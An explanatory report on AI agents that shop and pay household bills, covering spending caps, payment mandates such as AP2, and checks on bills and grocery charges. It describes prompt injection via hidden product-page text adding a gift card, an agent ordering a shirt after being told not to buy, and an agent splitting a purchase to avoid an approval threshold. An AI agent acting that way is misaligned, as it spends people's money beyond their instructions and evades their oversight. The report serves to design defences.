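# Letting an AI agent run household finances and buy groceries: spending authority, bill checking and human oversight

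## What a household purchasing and bill-paying agent does

A household purchasing and bill-paying agent is an AI system that buys goods and pays bills on a person's behalf. It works in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a shop's checkout and a bank connection. The account holder is the person who instructs the agent and whose money it spends. An instruction may cover a single errand, or it may be a standing one, such as "keep us stocked with milk", which covers purchases nobody has thought of yet.

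A standing order sends the same sum on the same day each month, and a subscription repeats a charge that the customer accepted once. Neither adjusts when circumstances change. An agent can, which is why people want one and why its payments need checking. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer questions and leave the user to decide and act. An agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out, including payment. In March 2026, when the CMA wrote this, the early shopping agents that consumers encountered typically searched, compared and started simple actions with the user's confirmation. In October, the American retailer Walmart announced a setting that lets a customer's agent buy without asking, up to a limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop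 for customers*.

### A grocery order, from list to doorstep

Suppose the account holder tells the agent to do the weekly shop for about $120. The agent starts with a shopping list, which leaves many details open. "Yoghurt", for example, doesn't specify the brand, size, fat content or number of pots. The agent fills these gaps using past behaviour. Digital Commerce 360's *Instacart debuts its new ChatGPT app* (2025) describes an app from the grocery delivery company Instacart that draws on earlier orders and favourite brands. Instacart's *Ordering Groceries With an AI Agent, Like OpenAI's Operator* gives pulp-free orange juice and gluten-free diets as examples of the preferences its data cover. This usually helps, but the agent is assuming that last month's shopping is a fair guide to this week's, and the account holder sees only the result.

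Next the agent searches the shop's catalogue, and sometimes the search comes back empty. *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated set of apps, prints the record of one such case. The request is for 10 kg of seedless grapes. The model, Gemini-3-Flash, searches for "seedless grapes", finds nothing, searches for "grapes", puts an item in the cart and checks out. The paper files this run among its correct cases, and perhaps the grapes were fine. Still, a customer who reads only that the checkout succeeded cannot tell that "seedless" dropped out of the search along the way. (Ten kilograms is also a lot of grapes to be wrong about.)

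Choosing between similar products also raises the question of whom the agent works for. In *AI Agents Want to Shop for You*, LaMontagne cites an economics paper that distinguishes "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform owns and lends to the customer, from agents that customers bring with them. The owner of a bowling-shoe agent has a reason to design it to favour the seller. Bob Hedges, a former chief data officer at Visa whom LaMontagne interviewed, says that AI platforms can take money for product placement with no obligation to tell the shopper. If an agent picks a more expensive yoghurt because of such a payment, the household will find no error to complain about.

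The agent also has to work out the total, which depends on delivery fees, minimum orders and coupons as well as shelf prices. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this with 291 simulated tasks, 90 of them takeaway or instant-delivery orders. Each task came with five or six coupons and a budget for the final price, including delivery. The best performer, GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched on, kept to the budget in 86.3% of tasks and met every requirement in 61.2%. With reasoning switched off, those figures fell to 61.9% and 14.4%.

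Those requirements were strict. A basket failed if a better combination of coupons existed or if the agent explained its choices badly. Where the budget was a range, spending too little also counted as a failure. A household would be happy with some of the baskets that failed. The tasks were also one-off purchases, such as a meal for a group, and a weekly shop with a long order history is probably easier. The drop between the two modes is harder to dismiss, because a customer may well not know which one is running.

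The agent then either pays or asks for approval first. *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (Shopifreaks, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Instacart was the only company with direct checkout inside a ChatGPT app, because OpenAI was shutting down its own general checkout there. A human Instacart shopper picks the goods in a nearby store and delivers them.

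Substitutions can come up before or after payment. In 2025, a reporter for AARP, the American organisation for older people, gave a grocery list and a budget to Operator, an early OpenAI agent. AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* recounts that the agent reported the ice cream was out of stock and asked whether a different brand of plant-based hot dogs would do. The reporter stopped it before it paid. After payment, the person collecting the order in the store finds more items out of stock, and somebody has to accept or refuse each replacement within minutes. If the agent does this, the household learns of the swap when it unpacks the bags.

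Last, the agent records the cost. The final charge often differs from the cart total because some items are swapped and others, such as meat and loose vegetables, are sold by weight. The agent's summary is not a safe substitute for the card statement. In tests by Li and colleagues, even GPT-5.5 with reasoning on gave a complete and correct account of prices, discounts and totals in only 90.4% of tasks. Reconciliation means comparing the bank's or card issuer's record, line by line, with orders, bills and deliveries.

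### A utility bill, from arrival to payment

Paying a bill looks simpler than making a purchase, because the supplier and the customer number stay the same each month. The agent finds the bill in an inbox or on the supplier's website and reads the amount, the due date and the payment details. It compares the amount with earlier bills, checks that the account holds enough money, picks a payment date, pays the bill and files the receipt.

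Paying a bill involves judgements that are easy to overlook. The agent has to decide whether an emailed bill really comes from the electricity company. If the bill is 40% higher than last month's, it has to decide whether cold weather explains the rise or whether the company estimated the meter reading. It can mistake a reminder for a second bill, and if the household already pays by direct debit, an agent that also pays the invoice pays twice. When there isn't enough money for everything due that week, most people would want to choose for themselves which bill to delay.

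Claude Duet, an agent that Anthropic released as a preview in October 2026, is not allowed to move money between bank accounts, even if the user approves (Help Net Security, *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue*, 2026). This seems to limit it to bills that a household can pay by card.

Other proposed agents would do more than pay incoming bills. The law firm Ashurst outlines an example from the CMA in which a personal shopping and finance agent monitors prices, negotiates offers and switches providers. Switching providers is a much bigger decision than paying a bill because it changes every later bill and may bring an exit fee or worse service that the household notices only in winter.

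### Four levels of access

*The Mills Review* (2026), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), ranks AI systems in financial firms by how much a person still does. Its five levels range from a human who uses AI as a tool, through "AI recommends, human decides" and "AI prepares, human authorises", to an AI that acts within boundaries while a human monitors it. The ranking covers firms' own staff, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the review also expects consumers to act as consultants and approvers of what agents do. Four levels are enough for a household.

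At the lowest level of authority, the agent can see balances, bills and past orders but cannot move money. The household gives up some privacy, and that loss can continue after it revokes access. Help Net Security notes that disconnecting an app from Duet does not erase what the agent has already stored in memory.

At the next level up, the agent proposes a purchase by filling a cart or drafting a payment, and the account holder places the order or sends the payment. If somebody reads the proposal before approving it, a bad one wastes only a few minutes.

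At the third level, the agent pays after the user approves. In Duet, the user sees a request showing the action, destination and content, and must approve each payment separately. The Paypers' *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet* describes the same step for small businesses, where the owner approves a purchase and the agent then pays with a virtual card.

At the fourth, the agent pays without asking for approval. From November 2026, Walmart plans to let customers choose between this and approving every purchase, with spending limits such as $50, $100 or $200. The company compares this to adding an authorised user to a credit card, The Straits Times reports.

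A household can give an agent several levels of authority at once, letting it view the savings account, buy milk without asking, and pay the gas bill only after approval. The FCA advises firms to decide where a person must approve an action based on its risk and whether it can be reversed. That advice suits households well, since the wrong milk costs little to replace but a two-year energy contract may be impossible to reverse. The FCA also warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to review.

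### What the agent pays with

Letting an agent pay can expose both the payment credentials and the money behind them. Recent services focus mostly on protecting the credentials. Walmart bars agents from card data, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Duet's users type passwords into an encrypted form that sends them straight to the browser, so the model never handles them. Visa replaces the 16-digit card number with a substitute, called a payment token, which the company told AARP only one agent can use. These measures make it harder to steal a card through an agent, but they don't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing while using the card as the system allows.

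| Means of payment | What the agent can spend | What a theft or leak exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Card saved at a shop | Anything the shop sells, up to the card's limit | The shop account, home address and order history |
| Virtual card or payment token | Whatever the restrictions on amount, seller or time allow | A number the account holder can cancel while keeping the real card |
| Prepaid card or separate account | The balance, plus any automatic top-up | The same balance |
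| Bank connection that only reads | Nothing | Income, debts, payees and habits |
| Bank connection that can pay | The main account, including any overdraft | The money for rent and everything else |

A prepaid card loaded with $150 limits losses to $150 without any special software, as long as automatic top-up is off. It works poorly for bills, though, because an unusually large payment will fail, which may lead to a late fee. Payment firms are adding mandates, which are signed records of what the account holder authorized, to older tools such as prepaid cards.

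### How a household loses money

Money can leave the account wrongly in at least seven ways.

- The agent misunderstands the instruction. "Get food in for the weekend" produces a party's worth of food for two people.
- It understands the instruction but picks the wrong item or quantity, such as six multipacks where the list meant six cans.
- The shop or supplier charges too much or charges twice, and the agent does not catch it. An agent can also cause the duplicate itself by retrying a checkout that seemed to fail.
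- A free trial or a pre-ticked "deliver monthly" box turns one purchase into a subscription.
- The seller is a fraud. The shop does not exist, or the bill is a copy of a real one with different bank details.
- Somebody plants instructions for the agent in text that it will read (prompt injection).
- A thief gets into the agent's account and with it everything the agent can pay for. Help Net Security passes on a warning from Anthropic that attackers could imitate its password forms.

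Prompt injection exploits a weakness that human shoppers don't quite share. A language model receives the account holder's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. It is trained to follow instructions but has no fully reliable way to distinguish the account holder's from anyone else's. A dishonest seller can therefore write on a product page, in white text on a white background, that every order must include a $50 gift card. A person wouldn't see this line, but the agent reads it and may add the card to the order. Such instructions can also appear in an email, a review or a PDF bill.

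One defence against planted text is to keep the approval decision outside the model that does the shopping. Anthropic does this with Duet's approval requests, and also runs a separate automated check outside the model on whether each action matches what the user intended. Text on a web page therefore cannot approve a request, but it may still influence what the agent asks for, so the account holder has to notice the gift card in the request.

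### Where groceries are a mild case, and where they are not

Most grocery mistakes are small. People order groceries often, buy familiar items and know what milk costs. They also see the goods within a day or so, which makes a wrong item much easier to spot than a wrong tariff. Walmart says its returns policy will still apply when an agent gets an order wrong, according to iProUP's *Walmart lanza agentes de IA que podrán hacer las compras*. But errors too small to notice add up over frequent orders, so an extra $3 on each weekly order comes to $156 a year.

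Returns work poorly for fresh food. A shop may refund the wrong bag of salad, but the customer still does not have the salad they wanted for dinner, and many people will not bother to claim the refund. The final price of goods sold by weight is not known until someone weighs them, so an approval given at checkout covers only an estimate.

Allergies are the serious exception. Kroger's digital chief told a trade conference that the American grocer's new assistant can build a basket for a dinner guest with several dietary constraints, according to Digiday's *How Kroger, Giant Eagle and DoorDash are building their agentic AI assistants*. This is the company's own claim, and the article gives no error rate. Even if the basket is right, the shop may run out of the nut-free biscuits. A replacement of the same size and price would pass every spending check, but it could contain nuts and put a child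 in hospital.

### Permission to pay and the account holder's wishes

An agent's spending authority is what it may pay for without asking, to whom, up to what amount and until when. Payment systems can enforce parts of this because they can check the amount, the seller and the date, but not whether the fridge is full or the family is about to leave for a fortnight. An agent can therefore overreach, meaning act beyond what the account holder asked for or would have allowed, without breaking any technical rule. In 2025 the AI agent Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post columnist, which AARP lists among the technology's early failures. Even a $50 limit would not have stopped a purchase like that.

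A spending limit can also block a payment the account holder wants. If the limit is $200, the agent will leave a $214 gas bill unpaid.

Some services try to compare the purchase with what the customer asked for. Duet does this with a separate check, and Visa told AARP that its system matches the shopper's logged instructions against what the agent is about to buy. The comparison is limited by how complete the instructions are. For example, "keep us stocked with milk" doesn't cover holidays. Walmart's rules forbid agents to go beyond what the customer requested, iProUP reports, and the company can block those that do. But a shop needs a trustworthy copy of the request to apply that rule at the checkout, and a spending limit does not provide one.

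## What spending limits and payment mandates can enforce

Most of the evidence on how well payment systems can enforce an agent's spending limits comes from specifications and security analyses. These show which purchases a limit would stop if every company implemented it correctly, but they contain almost no figures from real households.

### Six kinds of limit

A per-payment cap blocks any single payment above a set amount. It stops an order for 60 chickens instead of the 6 on the list, but it lets through ten separate orders for 6.

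A cumulative cap limits total spending over a period, so it would catch those ten orders, but it is harder to run because somebody has to track the total. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, separates rules that a system can check against the current payment alone from rules that depend on earlier payments, such as cumulative caps and limits on how often an agent may pay.

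A list of allowed sellers stops the agent from paying unknown shops. If the list includes the electricity company's bank details as well as its name, it also blocks payment of a copied bill with a fraudster's account number. Category limits are less precise because the card issuer usually sees the type of shop and the amount, but not the items bought. A "groceries only" limit can therefore still allow wine and gift cards from the supermarket.

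An expiry date ends the agent's authority at a set time. Without one, an agent told in June to buy a paddling pool if the price drops could still buy it in November. Short expiry dates are inconvenient for standing instructions, because a household that wants milk every week has to keep renewing the permission.

An approval threshold is an amount or other condition that determines when the agent must ask a person before paying. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a design for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, requires the owner to review the first payment to any new recipient. A household could use the same rule for bills, since the first payment to a new account is when it would lose money to a fake bill.

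Revocation withdraws the agent's authority before it expires. It stops later payments, but it doesn't recall an order that is out for delivery or cancel a subscription the agent has already agreed to.

A spending limit has to apply to the final price. Manifund's *Benchmarking for AI safety when spending human money*, a proposal to fund a test of agents that make payments, has no results yet, but its planned cases include a request for a charger under $50 that comes to $53.98 with shipping. The household also has to leave some room under the limit for goods sold by weight.

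### Where the check takes place

A household can write "never spend more than $100" in the agent's instructions, or it can set the same limit with the card issuer. The language model processes the written instruction along with the rest of its input and will often follow it. The card issuer's software declines any payment over the limit, whatever the model outputs.

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives an example of what happens when the limit stays with the agent. A customer asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The customer gave the agent's application access to the shop weeks earlier, and that access still permits checkout. The shop receives a valid credential and fills the order. The instruction not to buy stays in the agent provider's system, so the shop has no rule to apply.

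Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by agents. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection with today's agents, so it treats every language model in the chain as a possible attacker and requires conventional software, with no model involved, to do the checking.

In Wang's design, a separate program runs eight tests before the agent can pay, including a cap per payment, a list of allowed recipients, a minimum balance and a budget. The program reads the amount and the recipient from the payment itself, because a compromised agent could misdescribe them. It keeps the running totals where the agent cannot edit them. Only the owner can change the rules, and raising a limit requires a fingerprint or similar proof of identity.

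Spending limits and payment mandates work only if the agent has no other way to pay. Wang states that the guarantee is void if the agent can reach the signing functions directly. A household could easily make a similar mistake by setting a $100 cap in a digital wallet while the agent can still use the card saved in the supermarket account.

No one knows yet how often such checks would interrupt legitimate payments. Wang proposes to test whether the design blocks at least 90% of unauthorized payments while stopping or querying at most 5% of legitimate ones, but these figures are still hypotheses. For a household with three orders a week, 5% would mean about eight needless interruptions a year, which most people could probably tolerate.

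The check also has to come before the payment. A bank alert that arrives afterwards is useful, but the household then has to get its money back. With a cumulative cap, the system must reserve the amount when it approves the order. Suppose the agent has spent $130 of a $180 cap and places two $50 orders at once. If the system checks both before it records either, each seems to fit within the remaining $50, and total spending reaches $230.

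### Three orders of $58

A household might limit its agent to $100 per order and $180 a week, and require approval for any order above $60. The agent could still place three $58 orders in a week, spending $174 in total, without requesting approval.

The effect of a weekly cap also depends on how the week is counted. If the cap resets on Monday, the agent can place three $60 orders on Sunday and three more on Monday. Only orders above $60 need approval, so the agent can spend this $360 in two days without asking. A rolling cap counts the previous seven days, so it blocks Monday's orders and makes the money available again the following Sunday.

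| What the agent does | Spent if the cap resets on Monday | Spent under a rolling seven-day cap | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three $58 orders in one week | $174 | $174 | None |
| Three $60 orders on Sunday, three on Monday | $360 | $180 | None |
| One $75 order | $75 if approved | $75 if approved | One |
| One free trial | $0 at first | $0 at first | None |

An agent that restocks little and often will produce this pattern by accident. It could also split orders on purpose. In one of Manifund's planned cases, an agent divides a $130 purchase into two of $65 to stay below a $100 approval threshold. Zhang and colleagues call the general problem misuse under valid authorization, where each payment passes its own check and the breach appears only in the total.

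A running total helps only if it covers everything the agent can spend. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that acquire computing services and credentials. It pools all permissions that come from the same issuer and belong to the same controlling party, so a new permission cannot reset the count to zero. A household with two cards needs the same pooling, because two cards with a weekly cap of $180 each allow $360 a week, and neither issuer has a reason to block a purchase.

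One remedy is to apply the approval threshold to total spending since a person last reviewed it, instead of to each order, so that splitting an order doesn't avoid approval. With a $60 threshold, the first $58 order would go through, but the second would trigger a request because it would bring unreviewed spending to $116. The drawback is that people get more requests, and they give each one less attention as requests accumulate.

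### Commitments that cost nothing at first

A free trial passes every spending rule in the example because it costs $0. After a month, the seller charges $9.99 every month until somebody cancels. Each charge is far below $60, but a year of them comes to $119.88. Manifund lists a similar trap, a $1 trial that turns into $39 a month.

A cap enforced by the card issuer can count the later charges, because they arrive as card payments, but a cap in the agent's own software may miss them, because the seller now charges the card without going through the agent. Even the issuer's cap counts only payments that have already fallen due. A two-year energy contract costs nothing on the day of signing, and a $200 purchase split into four instalments starts with a payment of $50, which is below both the $60 threshold and the $100 cap.

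Zhu and Wang analyse this gap for cloud computing. In one of their examples, a task permits one active worker, but an agent signs up four free ones under four names. In another, a provider refunds a purchase but the login credential that came with it still works, so the agent keeps its access. They propose quarantining each thing an agent acquires until a separate check has established what that thing can do. Their software accepted all 20 harmless test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, but they wrote the tests themselves, and none involved household subscriptions.

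A household could require the agent to get approval for every new account, trial, instalment plan or contract, whatever the initial price. It could also give the agent a single-use virtual card. The seller's next charge would fail, but the contract may still be in force.

### How much can go before somebody looks

These pieces give a simple estimate of the most that a household could lose or commit before anybody notices:

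exposure = cap per period × number of periods until someone looks + commitments that no cap counts

If a household reads its statements every four weeks, an agent with the $180 weekly cap can spend up to 4 × $180 = $720 between readings when the cap is rolling. If the cap resets on Monday, the agent can spend up to $900, because 28 days that begin on a Sunday touch five calendar weeks. One subscription at $9.99 a month with a twelve-month minimum adds $119.88 if the cap does not count the seller's charges, which raises the totals to $839.88 and $1,019.88.

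This is an upper bound, and most of the money would normally go on food the household wanted. Checking more often is as effective as lowering the cap. Checking every two weeks instead of every four halves the first part. Cutting the cap to $90 also halves it, but the household then can't buy enough food. If nobody checks for 26 weeks, a rolling cap of $180 a week allows $4,680 of spending.

The formula omits the approval threshold and the per-order cap because they lower the maximum only if the agent cannot spend the same amount through smaller orders. The per-order cap is still worth having because a single huge mistake is more likely than a long run of medium ones.

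### Card tokens and spending controls

A payment token is different from a spending control, even when the same company provides both. The token can tie a payment to one agent, one seller or one purchase, while the control limits how much the agent may pay, how often and to whom.

Card networks describe their services for agents as combining spending limits with payment mandates. O'Brien (2025), in *Visa wants to give AI your credit card to buy groceries*, interviewed Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, when the company announced its pilot projects in April 2025. Forestell expected customers to set clear spending limits and conditions. He expected agents to check back with the buyer at first and later to receive instructions such as to spend up to $1,500 on any airline to get from A to B. An issuer can easily confirm from a card payment that the charge is within $1,500 and comes from an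 airline, but it is harder to tell whether the ticket goes to B. Visa later said that it compares purchases with the shopper's logged instructions, a check meant to close this gap.

Zhang and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives agents tokens that work within limits the customer sets. The card network authorizes each payment independently, which they object to because the repeated processing is costly for agents that make many tiny payments. That cost hardly matters to a household with a few orders a week, but applying a weekly cap to payments authorized one at a time requires a separate running total. Forestell doesn't specify who would keep that total, or whether it would reset each week or cover a rolling seven days.

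### How AP2 records a purchase

AP2 authorizes agents through signed mandates. Google announced it in September 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards.

The protocol splits the evidence into two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the shop. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider (for instance a digital wallet), the card network where there is one, and the shop's payment processor. UCP, a companion standard for online checkouts, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

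AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a purchase with the account holder present. In outline:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it to confirm the items and prices.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a confirmation screen that no language model controls.
3. The account holder confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
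4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current cart.
6. The payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart, and the payment goes ahead. The agent receives signed receipts for the order and the payment.

The two mandates refer to the same cart through a hash, a short code that software computes from the signed cart. If anyone changes an item or a price, the code no longer matches. A thief therefore can't use a payment mandate for $58 of groceries to buy a $58 gift card.

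AP2 uses "open" mandates for purchases made while the account holder is absent. In these, the account holder approves conditions in advance, such as acceptable products, allowed shops and a maximum price. Open mandates also specify the agent's cryptographic key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a cart that meets the conditions, it writes and signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase. The shop and the wallet each receive both versions of their own mandate and check the closed version against the open one. If either cannot tell whether a condition is met, it can return an error that requires the account holder to come back and approve the purchase in person.

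| Record | Who signs it | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | Shop | Items, quantities, prices | Shop, against the checkout mandate |
| Open checkout mandate | Account holder or agent's provider | Acceptable products, quantities, shops | Shop |
| Open payment mandate | Account holder or agent's provider | Amounts, payees, payment methods, budget, dates | Wallet, card network, payment processor |
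| Closed checkout mandate | Account holder or agent's provider; the agent if the account holder is absent | The signed cart and its hash | Shop |
| Closed payment mandate | Account holder or agent's provider; the agent if the account holder is absent | Payee, amount, payment method, hash of the same cart | Wallet, card network, payment processor |

The agent's provider appears in the table because AP2 allows two ways of signing. In one, the account holder signs with a key tied to a digital credential from a bank or another issuer. In the other, the provider shows the confirmation screen and signs with its own key, so the shop has to trust that the provider asked the account holder.

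### Fitting AP2 to a weekly shop

Some of AP2's conditions suit groceries well. The product condition lists acceptable product codes and a quantity for each line, and the cart must match the list exactly. An unrequested $50 gift card would make the cart fail, even within budget. A household with a nut allergy could list three safe brands of biscuit, and the agent couldn't check out with a fourth.

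This works only if the list is drafted carefully, and the agent does the drafting. It has to turn "yoghurt" into a set of product codes before the account holder can sign, and an account holder faced with forty lines of codes on a phone may not read them all. A mandate also doesn't settle what happens if an item turns out to be out of stock after checkout. AP2 leaves changes to an order to the shop's own commerce system, so the choice of nut-free biscuits is less protected once the shop starts picking the order.

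The $180 weekly cap is awkward to set in AP2, because a budget there is a running total for one mandate and never resets. A household could sign a new mandate every week, with a $180 budget and a seven-day expiry. Or it could combine a maximum of $180 per payment with a limit of one payment a week, but that would rule out a second purchase that week. Developers may define new conditions, such as a rolling cap, but a shop or wallet that doesn't recognize a condition must treat it as failed. Overlapping mandates bring back the problem of the two cards, because each budget counts only the payments made under its own mandate.

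The rules for repeat orders are unclear in another way. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one, so that it can't buy the same thing twice. Yet the protocol also has a recurrence condition that lets an agent use one payment mandate many times. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2, interprets the two rules together to mean that an agent may reuse a mandate only if its recurrence and budget conditions allow this and every cumulative limit still holds. That seems the sensible reading, but a wallet has to keep accurate totals to apply it.

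Setting an expiry date involves a similar compromise. AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish its task, and the mandates in its examples last one hour, but a standing instruction to buy milk needs a mandate that lasts for months. For longer mandates, the documentation recommends that the agent's provider notify the account holder of activity and offer a way to manage active permissions. It doesn't define how to manage them through an outside wallet, so a household that no longer trusts the provider may do better to cancel the card or token.

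AP2 can block some free trials. Its limit on amounts can include a minimum, and a minimum of one cent would block a checkout at $0, but not the $1 trial. The documentation for this limit is inconsistent about units. The definition specifies whole cents, and one sample mandate writes $200 as 20000, but the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who confuses dollars and cents could set a cap a hundred times too high or too low.

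AP2 shares only what each party needs, so the shop checks the products and the payment side checks the money. This protects privacy, since the wallet doesn't need data on what the family eats. It also means the wallet can't distinguish nappies from whisky at the same price, and the shop can't tell whether an order is the household's first or fifth that week.

### What a valid signature proves

AP2's documentation describes mandates as "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent" that addresses the risk of an agent misreading a request. If that were right, a signed mandate would guarantee that the account holder wanted the purchase.

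A valid signature shows that somebody with the right key approved the record and that nobody has altered it since. Together with the other checks, it ties the payment to one cart and shows that the cart met the signed conditions. This protects the transaction but not the choice behind it, because the agent has usually searched the shop, compared the products and drafted the mandate before anybody signs.

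Aviv and colleagues' main finding is that catalogue data, messages between agents and tool results all shape a mandate, but no signature on the mandate covers them. Their requirements for a secure system include a confirmation screen that displays the mandate faithfully. They also require shops and wallets to enforce the signed conditions, but state explicitly that this doesn't assume the conditions match what the user wanted. If a person asks for "the usual coffee" and approves a mandate for decaf without noticing, the mandate will pass every check.

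In laboratory tests, text supplied by sellers has steered shopping agents' choices while the signatures on the resulting purchases remained valid.

Aviv and colleagues catalogue 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rate eight as high risk in at least one of five system setups. Because no complete public installation was available, they built their own for testing and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The tests show that the attacks can work, but not how often they would succeed against a real wallet and supermarket, which might add their own fraud checks.

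The proposed remedies start before the user signs the mandate. Aviv and colleagues want the shop and the payment side each to run its own checks instead of trusting another party's. They also built a scanner that works out how a company has set up AP2, selects the threats that apply and tests for them. AP2 has the agent restate the purchase request before the user leaves, and it lets a shop require confirmation when the request doesn't name a specific product. Luitel suggests keeping the original request with the structured version the user approved, so that an investigator can find a mistranslation.

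None of these remedies ensures that the agent chooses well. Elsewhere, AP2's documentation makes a more modest and better-supported claim that enforcing the conditions limits the damage even if a manipulated agent chooses badly. The account holder's conditions determine that limit. A validly signed mandate can allow three named products at one shop for up to $20, which leaves little room for harm, or any payee up to $1,000, which leaves a lot.

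### Tracing a purchase back to its instruction

Records matter when a purchase goes wrong, because each company holds only its own part of the story. Luitel's essay, which Fortune published in August 2026, names five elements that have to be in place before anyone can establish whether a particular agent stayed within a particular task. Applied to a grocery order, they are:

1. **A link between account, agent and task.** A signed record shows that this account holder gave this agent this week's shop at a certain time.
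2. **Limits for that task.** The record states what the agent may do now, for example spend up to $120 at one supermarket, whatever wider access it received months ago.
3. **A link across the whole transaction.** The same reference number appears in the records of the agent's provider, the shop and the payment firm.
4. **A check before each action.** The shop compares the order with the limits before it accepts payment.
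5. **Records that reveal tampering.** If a company edits its log afterwards, others can detect the change.

In the shirt example, the second and fourth would have prevented the purchase, because the shop would have received a rule against buying and applied it at checkout. The other three help people work out afterwards what happened. Luitel adds that the reference number should be short-lived and contain no name or account number, because even a random number lets companies link a person's activities.

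AP2's open mandates tie a set of conditions to one agent's key. The cart's hash connects the shop's records with the payment firm's, and both firms check before the money moves. But AP2 doesn't require a record of the account holder's original words. If the account holder asked for "yoghurt, the small ones" and the agent ordered twelve large pots, the mandate alone would show only that somebody approved the large pots.

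The protocol also doesn't specify how long companies must keep mandates and receipts or how customers can get them. Law and bank terms, not the protocol, determine who bears a loss. For now, a household would benefit from saving its own copy of the instruction and the receipts.

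## Payment tests and the checking of bills, prices and receipts

Receipts protect a household only if a person or software compares them with what the household owed. A bill allows this comparison before payment, but much of the checking for groceries has to wait until the food arrives, because the shop settles weights and substitutions last.

### Checking a bill

A utility bill needs seven comparisons, and the agent should make all of them before it pays.

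| What to compare | With what | What a difference may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Payee and bank details | Details that a person verified on an earlier bill | A forged bill |
| Customer number and address | The household's own | Somebody else's bill |
| Billing period | The end date of the previous bill | Days that the supplier charges twice, or will charge later |
| Usage | Opening and closing readings, and the meter itself | An estimate or a misread meter |
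| Amount due | Usage × tariff, plus fixed charges and tax | A wrong tariff, an old balance or an extra fee |
| Amount due | Last month and the same month last year | Cold weather, a new appliance or a faulty meter |
| Invoice number | Earlier payments, including direct debits | A reminder that looks like a second bill |

Ordinary software can do nearly all of this checking once the agent has read the numbers off the bill. Only the comparison with earlier months needs much judgement. But the agent may misread a number, such as 620 as 820, and so raise a false alarm or, worse, make a wrong bill appear to add up. Checking that the closing meter reading minus the opening one equals the billed usage catches many of these errors.

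The strictest rule should apply when a bill shows changed bank details. The agent should not pay the bill until a person has phoned the supplier on a number from an older bill, since a forger would probably have replaced the phone number on the new one too.

### A $214 bill that adds up to $117.40

Suppose an electricity bill lists 620 kWh at $0.17 per kWh and a fixed $12 connection fee (the standing charge). The total should be 620 × $0.17 + $12 = $117.40, but the amount due is $214. A payment cap cannot detect this error because it limits only the amount, and a genuine winter bill could also be $214.

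The agent has to find out where the extra $96.60 comes from, and some arithmetic narrows the search:

- **An old balance.** If nobody paid last month's bill and it came to $96.60, the supplier has probably carried it over. The bank record settles this quickly. If the household did pay, the supplier has failed to credit the payment.
- **More usage.** At $0.17 per kWh, a $214 bill corresponds to about 1,188 kWh, nearly twice the listed usage. The supplier may be correcting earlier estimates that were too low.
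- **A higher price.** If 620 kWh is right, the household is paying almost $0.33 per kWh. A fixed-price deal may have ended.
- **Tax.** A 5% tax would add only $5.87, so tax alone cannot explain the gap.

If the bill and the bank record don't resolve it, the agent should ask the supplier to itemise the $96.60, confirm the tariff and state whether the meter reading was actual or estimated. The agent should also ask someone at home for a photo of the meter.

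Meanwhile, the agent may pay $117.40 if the payee check has passed, the account holder has allowed part payments and the supplier accepts them. If any of these conditions is not met, the agent should hold the whole amount and tell the account holder, because a part payment can still lead to a late fee. If the supplier collects by direct debit, the agent may be unable to withhold the payment, and a person has to contact the supplier or the bank before the collection date.

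A person should decide straight away if the bank details have changed, the supplier threatens disconnection or the explanation is a new tariff. In other cases, the decision can wait for the supplier's answer, but should be made at least, say, three working days before the due date. The agent also has to record the part payment. Otherwise, if the $96.60 proves to be owed, the agent could pay the original bill in full, and the household would have paid $331.40 in total.

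### Matching the order, the delivery and the charge

A grocery check needs three records: what the household ordered, what arrived and what the shop charged. Here is an invented small order:

| Item | Ordered | Delivered | Correct charge | Actual charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken at $9.00 a kilo | About 1 kg, $9.00 | 1.12 kg | $10.08 | $10.08 |
| Oat milk at $3.50 | 2 cartons, $7.00 | 2 cartons | $7.00 | $10.50 |
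| Nut-free biscuits | $4.20 | Another brand, $5.10 | $5.10 if the household accepts the swap | $5.10 |
| Spinach | $2.80 | None | $0 | $2.80 |
| Delivery fee | $5.95 | | $5.95 | $5.95 |
| **Total** | **$28.95** | | **$28.13** | **$34.43** |

The shop owes the household $6.30, for a third carton of milk and for spinach that never came. An agent that compares only totals could easily miss this. Weights and substitutions also change the total of a correctly billed order, so someone might set a tolerance of 20% above the estimate, which would allow any charge up to $34.74.

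The chicken costs more than the estimate and is correct. The biscuits pass the price check but still need the allergy check.

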